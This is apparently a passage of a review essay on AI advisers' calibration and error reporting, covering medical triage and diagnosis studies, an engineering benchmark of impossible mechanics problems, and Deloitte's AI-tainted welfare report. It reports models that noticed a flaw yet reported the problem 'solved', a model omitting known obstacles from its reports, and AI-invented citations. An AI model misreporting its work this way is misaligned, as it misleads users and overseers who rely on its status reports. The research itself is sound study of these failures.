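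Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tried two other ways of making a question uncertain, using 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and five models. The first was to leave the question intact and add a warning. The strongest warning said that the information might not be enough for a certain diagnosis. With it, GPT-5's average confidence fell only from 80.9% to 79.8%. The researchers count this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but a calibrated model should have kept its confidence where it was, because no clinical detail was missing and GPT-5's accuracy did not fall either (it went from 82.8% to 83.6%). Mistral-7B, a small open model, was more obviously overconfident, stating almost 99% confidence while getting only half the questions right.

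In the second test, the right option was replaced with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option on only 19.2% of the questions, while the older GPT-4o chose it on 38.2%. GPT-5 did worse on this measure, but its average confidence dropped to 69%, while GPT-4o's was still 86%. GPT-5 therefore gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 18.6% of the questions, against 42.8% for GPT-4o. A user who saw only the chosen option would be safer with GPT-4o, but might be safer with GPT-5 if they also saw the confidence score and heeded it.

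The wording of the new option makes these abstention rates hard to interpret. The questions still contained all their clinical facts, so a model that had worked out the right answer would have had no reason to call the information insufficient. "None of these" would have been a fairer option.

### Changing a diagnosis by the right amount

Doctors usually reach a diagnosis in steps, and at each step they need to judge how much a new finding should change their minds, if at all. Medical schools have long measured this skill with script concordance tests. Each question describes a patient and a proposed diagnosis or treatment, then adds a fact. The test-taker rates how much the fact strengthens or weakens the case for the proposal. For example, a question might propose a blood clot in the lung for a patient with chest pain. Learning that the patient has just taken a long flight should raise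 the probability of a clot, while learning that the patient has slightly high cholesterol should hardly change it. Examiners score each answer by comparing it with the answers of an expert panel.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* introduced a set of 750 such questions from ten sources. Results were available for 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the version that McCoy and colleagues published in 2025, which tested ten models. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 67.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. Reasoning models matched or beat students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

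The models' errors are more informative than their ranking. The models chose extreme responses too often, and they changed their assessment when a new fact should have made no difference. Models tuned for reasoning were especially prone to giving definite answers. If a patient mentioned an irrelevant detail, such an adviser might change its diagnosis and state the new one just as firmly.

These results are from models of 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The scoring may also favour doctors, because it rewards agreement with other doctors rather than correctness about a real patient. But a separate result is consistent with these findings. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study of 21 models that did better with comprehensive information about a patient. When information was lacking, they were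 weaker at drawing up a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A doctor who uses such an adviser can in principle catch its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors do so in a study in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

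Three graders, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

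The effect of a single wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points, because only three of the six recommendations in the flawed set were wrong. If the whole loss fell on those three cases, physicians scored about 28 points lower on them. According to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises medical research, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did would be even larger.

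Because the researchers planted the errors and assigned the advice at random, they can be confident that the wrong advice caused the lower scores. The trial can't show whether physicians would do better without an adviser, since every participant had access to one. Nor can it show how often an adviser errs in practice, because the researchers chose the error rate. Suppose that the same physicians would have scored 75% unaided, and that their average falls in proportion to the share *e* of cases with wrong advice. The adviser then helps on average if

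84.9 − 28*e* > 75,

or when *e* is below about 35%. The 75% is invented, and with an unaided score of 82% the limit would be only about 10%.

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. A researcher can plant an error in a case that the model would have got right and that a competent physician knows well. A model's own errors may occur more often in rare or confusing cases, where physicians are less able to notice them. But physicians would also get more of those cases wrong without advice, and a wrong recommendation does no extra harm when the physician would have made the same mistake anyway. Natural errors could therefore do more or less harm than planted ones, and this trial can't show which.

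A follow-up from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. All 72 physicians could see advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained planted errors. One group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to set realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for each case, averaged from the ratings of three models from different families and shown as a number with a red, amber or green light. The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

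This is encouraging because the cues needed no extra human expert, but planted errors are unusually easy for them to catch. The researchers put the mistakes into one model's advice, so the three other models had no particular reason to share them. Without planting, different models often make the same errors. In the software experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, three models from different companies mostly made the same overoptimistic predictions. If none of the four medical models knew about a rare disease, the light could turn green on a wrong diagnosis, and the physician might check it less than they would without the light. The researchers also tested both cues together, so the effect of the light can't be separated from that of the benchmark score.

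### Advice for people at home

Patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms know less medicine than the physicians in these trials, so they are less able to check the answer, and their most important question is often how soon to see someone. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, which the company says is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Within weeks about 40 million people a day were using it, according to OpenAI figures in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

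Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 vignettes and presented each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care. ChatGPT Health chose one of four levels of urgency for each: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. It rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, an error known as under-triage.

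That figure made headlines, but it comes from 64 answers about only two conditions. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones.

| Emergency | Missed with test results | Missed with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
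| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Over all six conditions, the rate of under-triage is 17%. Neither rate is a good estimate for emergencies in general, since each depends on which conditions the researchers included. Comparing the rows is more useful, because it shows that ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with classic signs but often missed one that was still developing.

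In some of the asthma replies, the system identified the patient's carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, then described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Its stated confidence would not have helped a user much in telling right recommendations from wrong ones either. Average confidence was 79.3% for right recommendations and 76.1% for wrong ones, according to the study's peer review file. This small difference arose mostly because some vignettes were easier than others. Among answers to the same vignette, more confident answers were not more accurate.

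The advice also changed in response to details that should not have mattered. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels were both acceptable, adding a remark such as someone playing down the symptoms raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. In one vignette about a patient who had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, the message directing users to a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them.

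Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much of the 52% came from the test itself. The original prompt required a single-letter answer, even if the system would normally ask a question first. The researchers ran the original vignettes through six other models and varied the format. On the two emergencies behind the 52% figure, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the rate was 50% if the models could answer in prose and 21% with the same patient wording and a forced letter.

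Every prose answer counted as a miss recommended seeing a doctor soon, typically the same day, which the graders had to record as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all the vignettes, 60% of the prose answers made the next step depend on something the patient could check. For example, an answer might recommend going to hospital if a blood sugar reading was above a certain level, and a single-letter answer can't express such a plan. A physician who reviewed a small sample rated 20 of 23 replies as clinically safe and did not agree that the asthma case required the emergency department.

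The experiment shows that an under-triage rate for "AI triage" means little without the format used to measure it. The team could not test ChatGPT Health, so the experiment does not clear it of under-triage. With the original prompt, the other models also sent the patient with only asthma symptoms to the emergency department in just 4 of 12 attempts. If this was a failure, at least this one was common to several systems.

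Chatbots missed fewer cases in a test of psychiatric emergencies, but their stated confidence was even less useful. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 vignettes. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. In many of these cases, their responses identified that the person was getting much worse but gave too much weight to the absence of a standard alarm sign, such as active suicidal intent. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 cases and on 95.6% of all the vignettes, although the best one chose the right triage level only 72% of the time.

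In a randomised experiment, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek (*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*). Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used any source they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care.

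Much was lost in the conversation because people left out symptoms that the model needed and did not always adopt its correct suggestions. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the result suggests that any test in which a researcher types in a complete case may overstate how well a model would do with patients. A patient who doesn't know that a symptom matters has no reason to mention it, and the model can't lower its confidence to allow for a symptom that it has no reason to suspect. The waterworks manager likewise didn't know to mention the river's chloride level.

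### Models against doctors, and alongside them

The trials of wrong advice don't measure how much doctors gain from good advice, and an early attempt to measure this found almost no gain. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose up to six vignettes, either with GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or with those sources alone (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

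The physicians had access to an adviser that did better than they did, but it hardly helped them. One reason may be that the researchers wrote a careful prompt for the model working alone, while the physicians asked their own questions and mostly had little experience with such tools. The physicians may also have dismissed good suggestions, whereas those in the Pakistani trial followed bad ones. These findings are compatible because people who cannot tell right advice from wrong will tend to make both mistakes, and which one appears in a trial depends on how good the advice is.

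Later models have a clearer lead. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 series, from 2024, with hundreds of physicians. On five patient-management vignettes, o1-preview had a median score of 89%. In an earlier study of the same cases, physicians had scored 34% with conventional resources and 41% with GPT-4. On the six diagnostic vignettes from the Goh trial, o1-preview's median was 97%, but with so few cases its advantage over the physicians was not statistically significant.

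Their most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two attending physicians each used the same text to list possible diagnoses at three points in the visit. Two other physicians graded the lists and could almost never tell which were the model's. The table shows how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

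| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the first physician was widest on arrival, when the least information was available. Compared with admission, o1 scored about 15 points lower on arrival, and the two physicians scored 24 and 20 points lower. This is consistent with the finding that models are weak when information is lacking, because a model can get worse with less information and still be ahead if doctors get worse too.

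Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. The doctors could not see or talk to the patients, which removed much of their advantage. Emergency staff also focus less on naming the disease than on deciding who needs treatment first and where each patient should go. In a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. However, the model was already old when the study appeared, and the researchers expect newer ones to do at least as well.

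According to NEJM Clinician, Google's medical model AMIE also outperformed unassisted physicians on more than 300 difficult published cases, even though the physicians had the test results and AMIE had only the history of the illness.

Evidence from real consultations is scarcer, and the best-known study is from Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI on the study. Some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which checked their notes during the visit and alerted them to possible mistakes, and others worked without it. Independent physicians reviewed visits from both groups. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

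These are relative reductions, so most errors remained, and patients in the two groups did not report significantly different recoveries. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result. But the study measured the net effect on ordinary patients of the mix of good and bad advice that an adviser naturally gives, which no trial with planted errors can do. Unlike in the other trials, the clinician made a judgement first and the tool interrupted only when it disagreed, so clinicians had less occasion to adopt its answer without thinking.

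### How well doctors judge their own knowledge

The case for a human fallback rests partly on the idea that doctors know when to ask for help. Brodeur and colleagues provide some evidence on this by comparing GPT-4 and o1-preview with a nationally representative sample of 553 practitioners, most of them physicians. The practitioners had read five primary care cases and estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result, which is a way of stating confidence in a diagnosis. Their estimates varied far more than those of either model. In a case of possible cardiac ischaemia (poor blood flow to the heart), o1-preview was also much closer than the practitioners, after the test result, to the reference value that an expert panel had set from the medical literature.

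The spread means that many practitioners were far from the reference value, since two doctors who put the same patient's risk at 20% and 80% can't both be near it. It does not show that doctors are overconfident, because errors in both directions can cancel out, and it does not show whether those who were far off knew they were guessing. The comparison also favors the models a little, since 553 people will differ more than repeated answers from one system. A doctor's misjudgement affects that doctor's patients, and a colleague may well judge differently, whereas a model that is consistently wrong about a test result will mislead everyone who asks about it.

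Doctors also disagree about what the right answer is. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to rate the urgency of their psychiatric vignettes on a four-level scale, and two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time. Some of the errors that researchers attribute to a model must therefore be cases on which competent doctors differ. An adviser that gave 95% confidence in such a case would be overconfident even if its answer matched the official one.

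On script concordance tests, by contrast, senior doctors were better than the models at recognising when a new fact should not change their minds. Together these results suggest that doctors handle some kinds of uncertainty better than the tested models and others worse. They don't support relying on the doctor's own confidence as a safeguard in every case.

### When there is no doctor

The harm from an adviser depends on what patients would have done without it. Many would have used a search engine, asked a relative, or waited to see whether the symptoms went away. ChatGPT Health sent 48% of the patients in its two original emergency scenarios to the emergency department. If 30 in every 100 such patients would have gone to hospital unprompted, and all of them followed its advice instead, 18 more would go. If 70 would have gone unprompted, 22 fewer would go. An adviser with the same 52% error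 rate would therefore help the first group and endanger the second, and the test results alone can't show which group is larger. Bean and colleagues included a control group for this reason, and they found no clear benefit from the models of that time.

Advice that is too cautious also does harm. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of cases the researchers judged safe to watch at home, and 97% of the chatbots' errors in the psychiatric test were overestimates of urgency. Some of this caution may be sensible. If missing an emergency does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary trip to hospital, a patient should go whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 50, and most of those who go will not have needed to.

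But the right threshold depends on the patient. For someone who would lose a week's wages and travel all day, an unnecessary trip might do five times as much harm, which would raise the threshold to 1 in 10. Without information about how far away the hospital is, an adviser can't apply the right threshold, however well calibrated it is. It may also need to give a different kind of answer. A person with no doctor within reach can't follow a recommendation to see one within 48 hours, and needs to know what to do in the meantime and which changes in their condition would justify the journey. The conditional plans that Fraile Navarro and colleagues saw in prose answers come closest to this, but they get no credit on a test that accepts only one of four letters.

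## What has been found in engineering?

Engineering advice can be easier to mark fairly than medical advice, because doctors often disagree about the right diagnosis, while many engineering questions have an answer that follows from known equations. Researchers can sometimes also prove that a question has no answer. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses such proofs to test whether language models reject impossible problems. Engineers already use AI to help design parts of structures, according to the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, and an adviser that answers an impossible question gives them figures for something that can't exist.

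### A beam that lifts off its bed

Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is sound, and the other differs by a single value or assumption that makes the situation physically impossible. In late September 2026 they gave both versions to fourteen models, without mentioning that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". They counted a reply as a rejection if it ended with "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer.

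Six of the pairs concern a beam on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down, like a plank lying on soft ground. In one pair, the beam is 7.8 metres long and carries a load near the middle and another, about four times as heavy, towards the right. The heavy load presses the right side into the bed and tips up the left side, so that 2.15 metres of the beam lift off the bed and the left end rises by 3.49 millimetres. Both versions of the problem include a reading from a gauge at that end. The sound version gives the correct reading of 3.49 millimetres upwards, but the flawed version gives 2.84 millimetres downwards, which is impossible with these loads on this bed.

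Given the flawed version, GPT-6 Astra calculated the uplift, pointed out that the gauge contradicted it and reported "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction, but solved the problem without the gauge and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge as proof that the end had stayed down. Claude Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the false reading.

The other flawed problems include a beam carrying more than its collapse load and a turbine disc spinning faster than its burst speed. Two independent methods had to agree on every numerical answer to one part in a million, and a third program confirmed the flaws in three of the five groups of problems. These checks matter because answer keys can be wrong. Yang and Wang cite an audit that revised almost half the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so some of the apparent overconfidence on that exam may come from errors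 in its questions or answers.

### Flaws that the model had noticed

Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, received a total of 90 flawed problems and failed to reject 12 of them. The models stated the flaw in all 12 replies. In 11 of these, the model then solved a corrected version of the problem but still reported the original as "solved". In the other reply, the model's figures did not match any possible state of the beam.

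Noticing a limit and reporting it are therefore separate abilities, and these models mostly failed at reporting. OpenAI found something similar when GPT-6.2 Astra left known obstacles out of its reports. Here the reply included the warning, but the status contradicted it. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the correction and might welcome it, since a faulty gauge is a plausible explanation. A program that read only the status would treat the problem as solved. In five of the 11 replies the correction appeared only in the prose, so even a program that read all the structured fields would miss it. A manager who skipped to the final figures would also miss it.

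Two AI raters classified the replies and a third settled their disagreements, with no check by a human expert. However, a separate comparison of the models' figures with the answer keys supports the finding that the models had solved corrected versions of the problems. A more serious limitation is that eight of the 12 missed flaws involved the gauge, which is easy to set aside. The models might fail differently when a flaw has no such obvious repair.

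The models did worse at catching flaws, such as missing data and false premises, in an easier set of standard problems. On the main test, the seven best solvers missed 13 of 210 flaws, never because they failed to examine the relevant part of the problem. On the easier set, they missed 43 of 140, and in 25 of those cases the reply neither checked nor mentioned the flaw. The two sets contained different kinds of flaw, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that a model will catch a false premise just because the problem is easy.

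### Solving a problem and rejecting one

Yang and Wang also gave the models 25 ordinary problems of the same difficult types as those in the main test. This table shows seven of the fourteen models.

| Model | Ordinary problems solved (of 25) | Flawed problems rejected (of 30) | Sound versions rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
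| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |

Models that solved more ordinary problems generally rejected more flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70 across the fourteen models. But Opus 4.8 solved more ordinary problems than GPT-5.5 and rejected only a quarter as many flawed ones. Lack of skill can't fully explain Opus 4.8's few rejections, because it solved the sound version of 25 problems but rejected the flawed version of only five of them.

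gpt-oss-120b, a small open model, rejected more sound problems than flawed ones. Each time, the reason it gave was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand, not that the problem was flawed. Yang and Wang count its 14 rejections of sound problems as false alarms. But the model solved none of the 30 sound problems, so "cannot solve" accurately described its own ability. Haiku 4.5 also solved none of them but never reported "cannot solve".

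A model can thus fail to report two different limits, a flaw in the problem and its own lack of skill. The main score covers only the first, but the published counts also cover the second. The fourteen models received 30 sound problems each, 420 in total, and failed to solve 119. They marked only 22 of those 119 "cannot solve", and 14 of the 22 came from gpt-oss-120b. Some of the other 97 were calls that ended without a reply, and the rest were wrong answers given without that warning. Even a model that is good at rejecting impossible problems may not report that it cannot solve a possible one.

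### A different status to choose from

Yang and Wang then retested four Anthropic models with the original reply format and a new one. In the new format, they replaced the "cannot solve" option with "flawed" and asked the model for the type of defect and a reason, but did not tell it to check the problem. Each cell in this table gives the number for the original format first, then the number for the new one.

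| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Sound problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

Rejection rose significantly in three models and was already high in the fourth, Sonnet 5.5. Three of the four models solved fewer sound problems. A usage limit cut short the run with Sonnet 5.

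One possible reason for the rise is that "flawed" describes a problem the model has just repaired and solved better than "cannot solve" does. This can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses, so Yang and Wang suggest that the new format may also prompt models to look for flaws.

Whether the new format is worth using depends on how common flawed problems are. They made up half of this test but are probably much rarer in ordinary work. Let *e* be the share of problems that are flawed. With the new format, Opus 4.8 rejected 21 more flawed problems out of 30 and solved 5 fewer sound ones, so it gives more correct replies overall only if

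21*e* > 5(1 − *e*),

or when *e* is above about 19%. For Sonnet 5.5, which gained 3 and lost 4, the threshold is 57%. If missing a flaw does ten times as much harm as failing to solve a sound problem, the thresholds drop to about 2% and 12%. Opus 5 improved on both counts, so for that model the new format is better at any share. With so few problems these thresholds are rough, but they show why a developer should test a warning on sound problems as well as flawed ones.

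The retest also showed that results can change quickly. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the flawed problems in three earlier runs with the original format, but about a day later it rejected 12, with the same prompts and reported model name. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the service had changed or the model varies this much between runs. They had switched off the models' tools, so their results may not apply to an adviser that can run engineering software.

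### Errors in design

Unlike most mechanics problems, which have one right answer, design tasks have many acceptable ones. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, therefore tested designs by simulation. Their benchmark, EngDesign, contains 101 tasks in nine fields, ranging from robot controllers to load-bearing structures. OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34% of the tasks. That figure is now out of date, but they also recorded the kinds of mistakes the models made.

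The researchers examined the failed designs of three models and labelled each error. For two of the models, the errors divided as follows:

| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Missing engineering knowledge | 32% | 31% |
| Breaking a stated constraint | 32% | 36% |
| Applying a textbook pattern that does not fit | 16% | 11% |
| Inventing equations, parameters or other content | 12% | 13% |
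| Miscalculating | 6% | 7% |
| Other | 2% | 3% |

A user who rechecked the arithmetic would therefore have found few of the errors. Broken constraints are easier to catch, because the user wrote the constraints and may be able to check the design against them. Missing knowledge is the hardest to catch without an expert, and it caused the waterworks adviser's mistake about chloride.

Competence also varied greatly between related fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed half its attempts at the 13 structural tasks but none at the 7 mechanical ones. The exact rates mean little with so few tasks, but a user could easily have assumed that skill in one field implied skill in the other.

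In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that a model's accuracy varied widely even within one simple kind of problem. They asked Llama 3.3, an open model, how much force each support of a ten-metre beam must provide. They moved the load along the beam one metre at a time and repeated each question 500 times. With a support at each end, the model averaged 87% accuracy for a single load at one point. When part of the beam stuck out beyond its support and the load was on that part, accuracy fell sharply, and for one combination of loads it was below 10%. The wording of the questions hardly changed, so a novice who had seen the model handle a dozen ordinary beams would have had no reason to expect the drop.

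The same model was right more than 99% of the time when it was given worked examples and wrote code for a standard structural program, which did the calculation. Feedback from software can also help. In the EngDesign study, o3 passed almost 60% of a smaller set of tasks after ten rounds of revising its designs based on how they had performed. Neither the model nor the user had to judge the model's competence, because the simulator detected the failures. But a simulator can detect only the kinds of failure its builders included, so the waterworks adviser's answer would have passed a simulator that left out chloride.

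Newer systems often use ordinary software to calculate the numbers. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimates the probability that part of a structure will fail. Language models set up the problem, choose a method and write the code, and a conventional solver calculates the result. This prevents a model from inventing the final figure, but not from choosing an unsuitable method, which Jeon and colleagues warn can give "a numerically valid but inaccurate estimate". The system asks the user to confirm the main decisions, but its intended users lack advanced training in this kind of analysis and may be unable to tell whether the method is suitable.

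Recent models are much better at standard mechanics. In Yang and Wang's easier set, 11 of 13 models solved at least 45 of the 52 ordinary problems, and four solved them all. But Yang and Wang also cite harder sets of physics and strength-of-materials questions on which even the best model scored below 60%. They point out that newer benchmarks that use a simulator or design checker still score only the answer. Such benchmarks can't show whether a model would question a faulty request.

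### Why nobody notices

Engineers get a simulator's results soon after finishing a design, but a mistake in a real building may not become apparent for decades. In *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority* (Lawrence), a director at the engineering firm Arup explains that a design error may only appear in an exceptional storm, snowfall, fire or earthquake. An engineer could make the same mistake for years and have an impressive list of completed buildings, all of them flawed. Even when someone discovers a mistake, the people involved usually keep it confidential.

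If a flaw shows only in a storm that has a 2% chance of occurring in any year, about 82% of the buildings with that flaw would still look sound after ten years (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). A client could then learn almost nothing about this kind of mistake from a track record, which Goldman considers the best evidence of expertise. An AI adviser's record would have the same weakness.

Users may also mistake neat output for competent work. There is a precedent in reports to CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), a British scheme through which engineers share safety concerns. The cases below show what can happen when people use technical software without the knowledge to judge its results, though none of them concern language models.

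In one case that CROSS UK describes, a person with no qualification in civil or structural engineering designed retaining walls 1.2 metres high, relying entirely on a computer program that produced more than 40 pages of output. A chartered engineer who checked the design for a surveyor concluded that the walls could overturn, because the designer had miscalculated the bending forces and never shown that the walls would balance. Small details matter in such a design because the bending at the base of a wall grows with the cube of the height of the soil behind it. Raising the soil from 1.1 to 1.2 metres increases the bending by about 30%. The number of pages may have made the work look thorough, much as longer explanations made readers more confident in a language model's answers in the Steyvers experiments.

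CROSS UK's *Report 1236* describes a house whose owner wanted to remove a load-bearing wall. The designer had never visited the site, made no allowance for wind and did not show how the new steel frame would resist swaying. The engineer who later reviewed the work warned that computer-generated calculations can look professional to a client and still be wrong. The builder recognised that the design was unsatisfactory and stopped work, possibly preventing a collapse.

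The same design was excessive in other places, with two members that carried no load and new foundations where the existing ones were good enough. A homeowner would probably never have discovered this, because a house with unnecessary steel still stands up.

Qualified people miss errors too. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we’re learning from CROSS* describes a concrete slab that cracked after builders gave it less than half the reinforcement it needed. Nobody had checked the computer model behind the design with a basic hand calculation. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Safety lessons from CROSS UK reports* describes an eight-storey building whose drawings, produced from a computer model, lacked several columns. Nobody noticed the omission before construction began.

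Review by a second engineer does not guarantee a sound design either. Radio New Zealand's *Failed Tauranga car parking building* (2026) reports on a nine-storey building whose designer had more than 30 years' experience and an unblemished record. The reviewing engineer found several faults but did not properly follow them up, and signed a statement that the design complied. Consultants later found 39 defects. The city council spent $25 million on the project before selling the building for $1. No AI was involved, but a fair comparison between AI advisers and the engineers who would otherwise do the work should count failures like this among the engineers' errors.

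Language models might catch some of these errors. Yang and Wang also planted one wrong step in each of 21 worked solutions and asked thirteen models to check them. Twelve models detected at least 19 of the errors, and false alarms were rare. Opus 4.8, which had rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible problems, detected all 21. Such a check could have helped the unqualified wall designer. But finding one planted mistake in an otherwise correct solution is easier than judging a whole design, and the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* advises against using language models as independent checkers.

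### Few public failures

Few public reports attribute an engineering failure to advice from an AI system, but this is only weak evidence that such advice is safe. Many firms have used capable models for only a short time, and a fault with a 2% chance of showing each year has only about a 4% chance of showing within two years. Investigators may also blame the engineer who signed a calculation and not record which tool produced it. On the other hand, some mistakes never cause a failure because a competent person corrects them first.

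In one small example, a Dutch couple with no construction experience built a tiny house in 2025. They told Business Insider that they had constantly asked ChatGPT for advice, according to UNIAN's Ukrainian article *Сімейна пара побудувала будинок з нуля за допомогою ChatGPT*. They used it to decide what to buy, in what order, and how to divide their budget. Its answers were sometimes false, and they needed experienced people to correct the errors. The woman's father helped with the plumbing and wiring, and an architect friend advised on ventilation and insulation. The couple thought they could have built the house with AI alone, but much more slowly and to a much lower standard.

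## What has been found in advice to governments?

Public failures involving AI are easier to find in government than in engineering, partly because governments publish much of the advice they receive. In the best-known cases, someone outside the government noticed that an official document cited works that do not exist.

### Australia's welfare review

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations uses a computer system to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations, for example by suspending their payments. In December 2024 the department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the system's code followed the law and departmental policy. The subject was sensitive because a royal commission had found that an earlier automated scheme, Robodebt, calculated welfare debts unlawfully.

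Deloitte's report was dated 4 July 2025. In a letter to the Department of Finance that September, Deloitte (2025) described two uses of AI. The first was a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the code, which the employment department had approved. The second came after the review, when Deloitte's team used language models to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Completing a citation can require an isolated fact, such as a year or a publisher, and models often get such facts wrong. The team had learned to check AI output against its sources, and did review it, but missed some of the errors.

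Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book he had never heard of, attributed to a colleague but with a title outside her field. He told the Associated Press (2025) that the book was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted the press. A newspaper contacted Deloitte on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report.

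The department published a corrected version in October. Deloitte had removed a dozen references to two nonexistent works by Rudge's colleague and an invented quotation from a judge, whose name it had also misspelt (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). The reference list shrank from 141 works to 127 (Jacobs, *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund*). The department issued further corrections in February 2026, according to the page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

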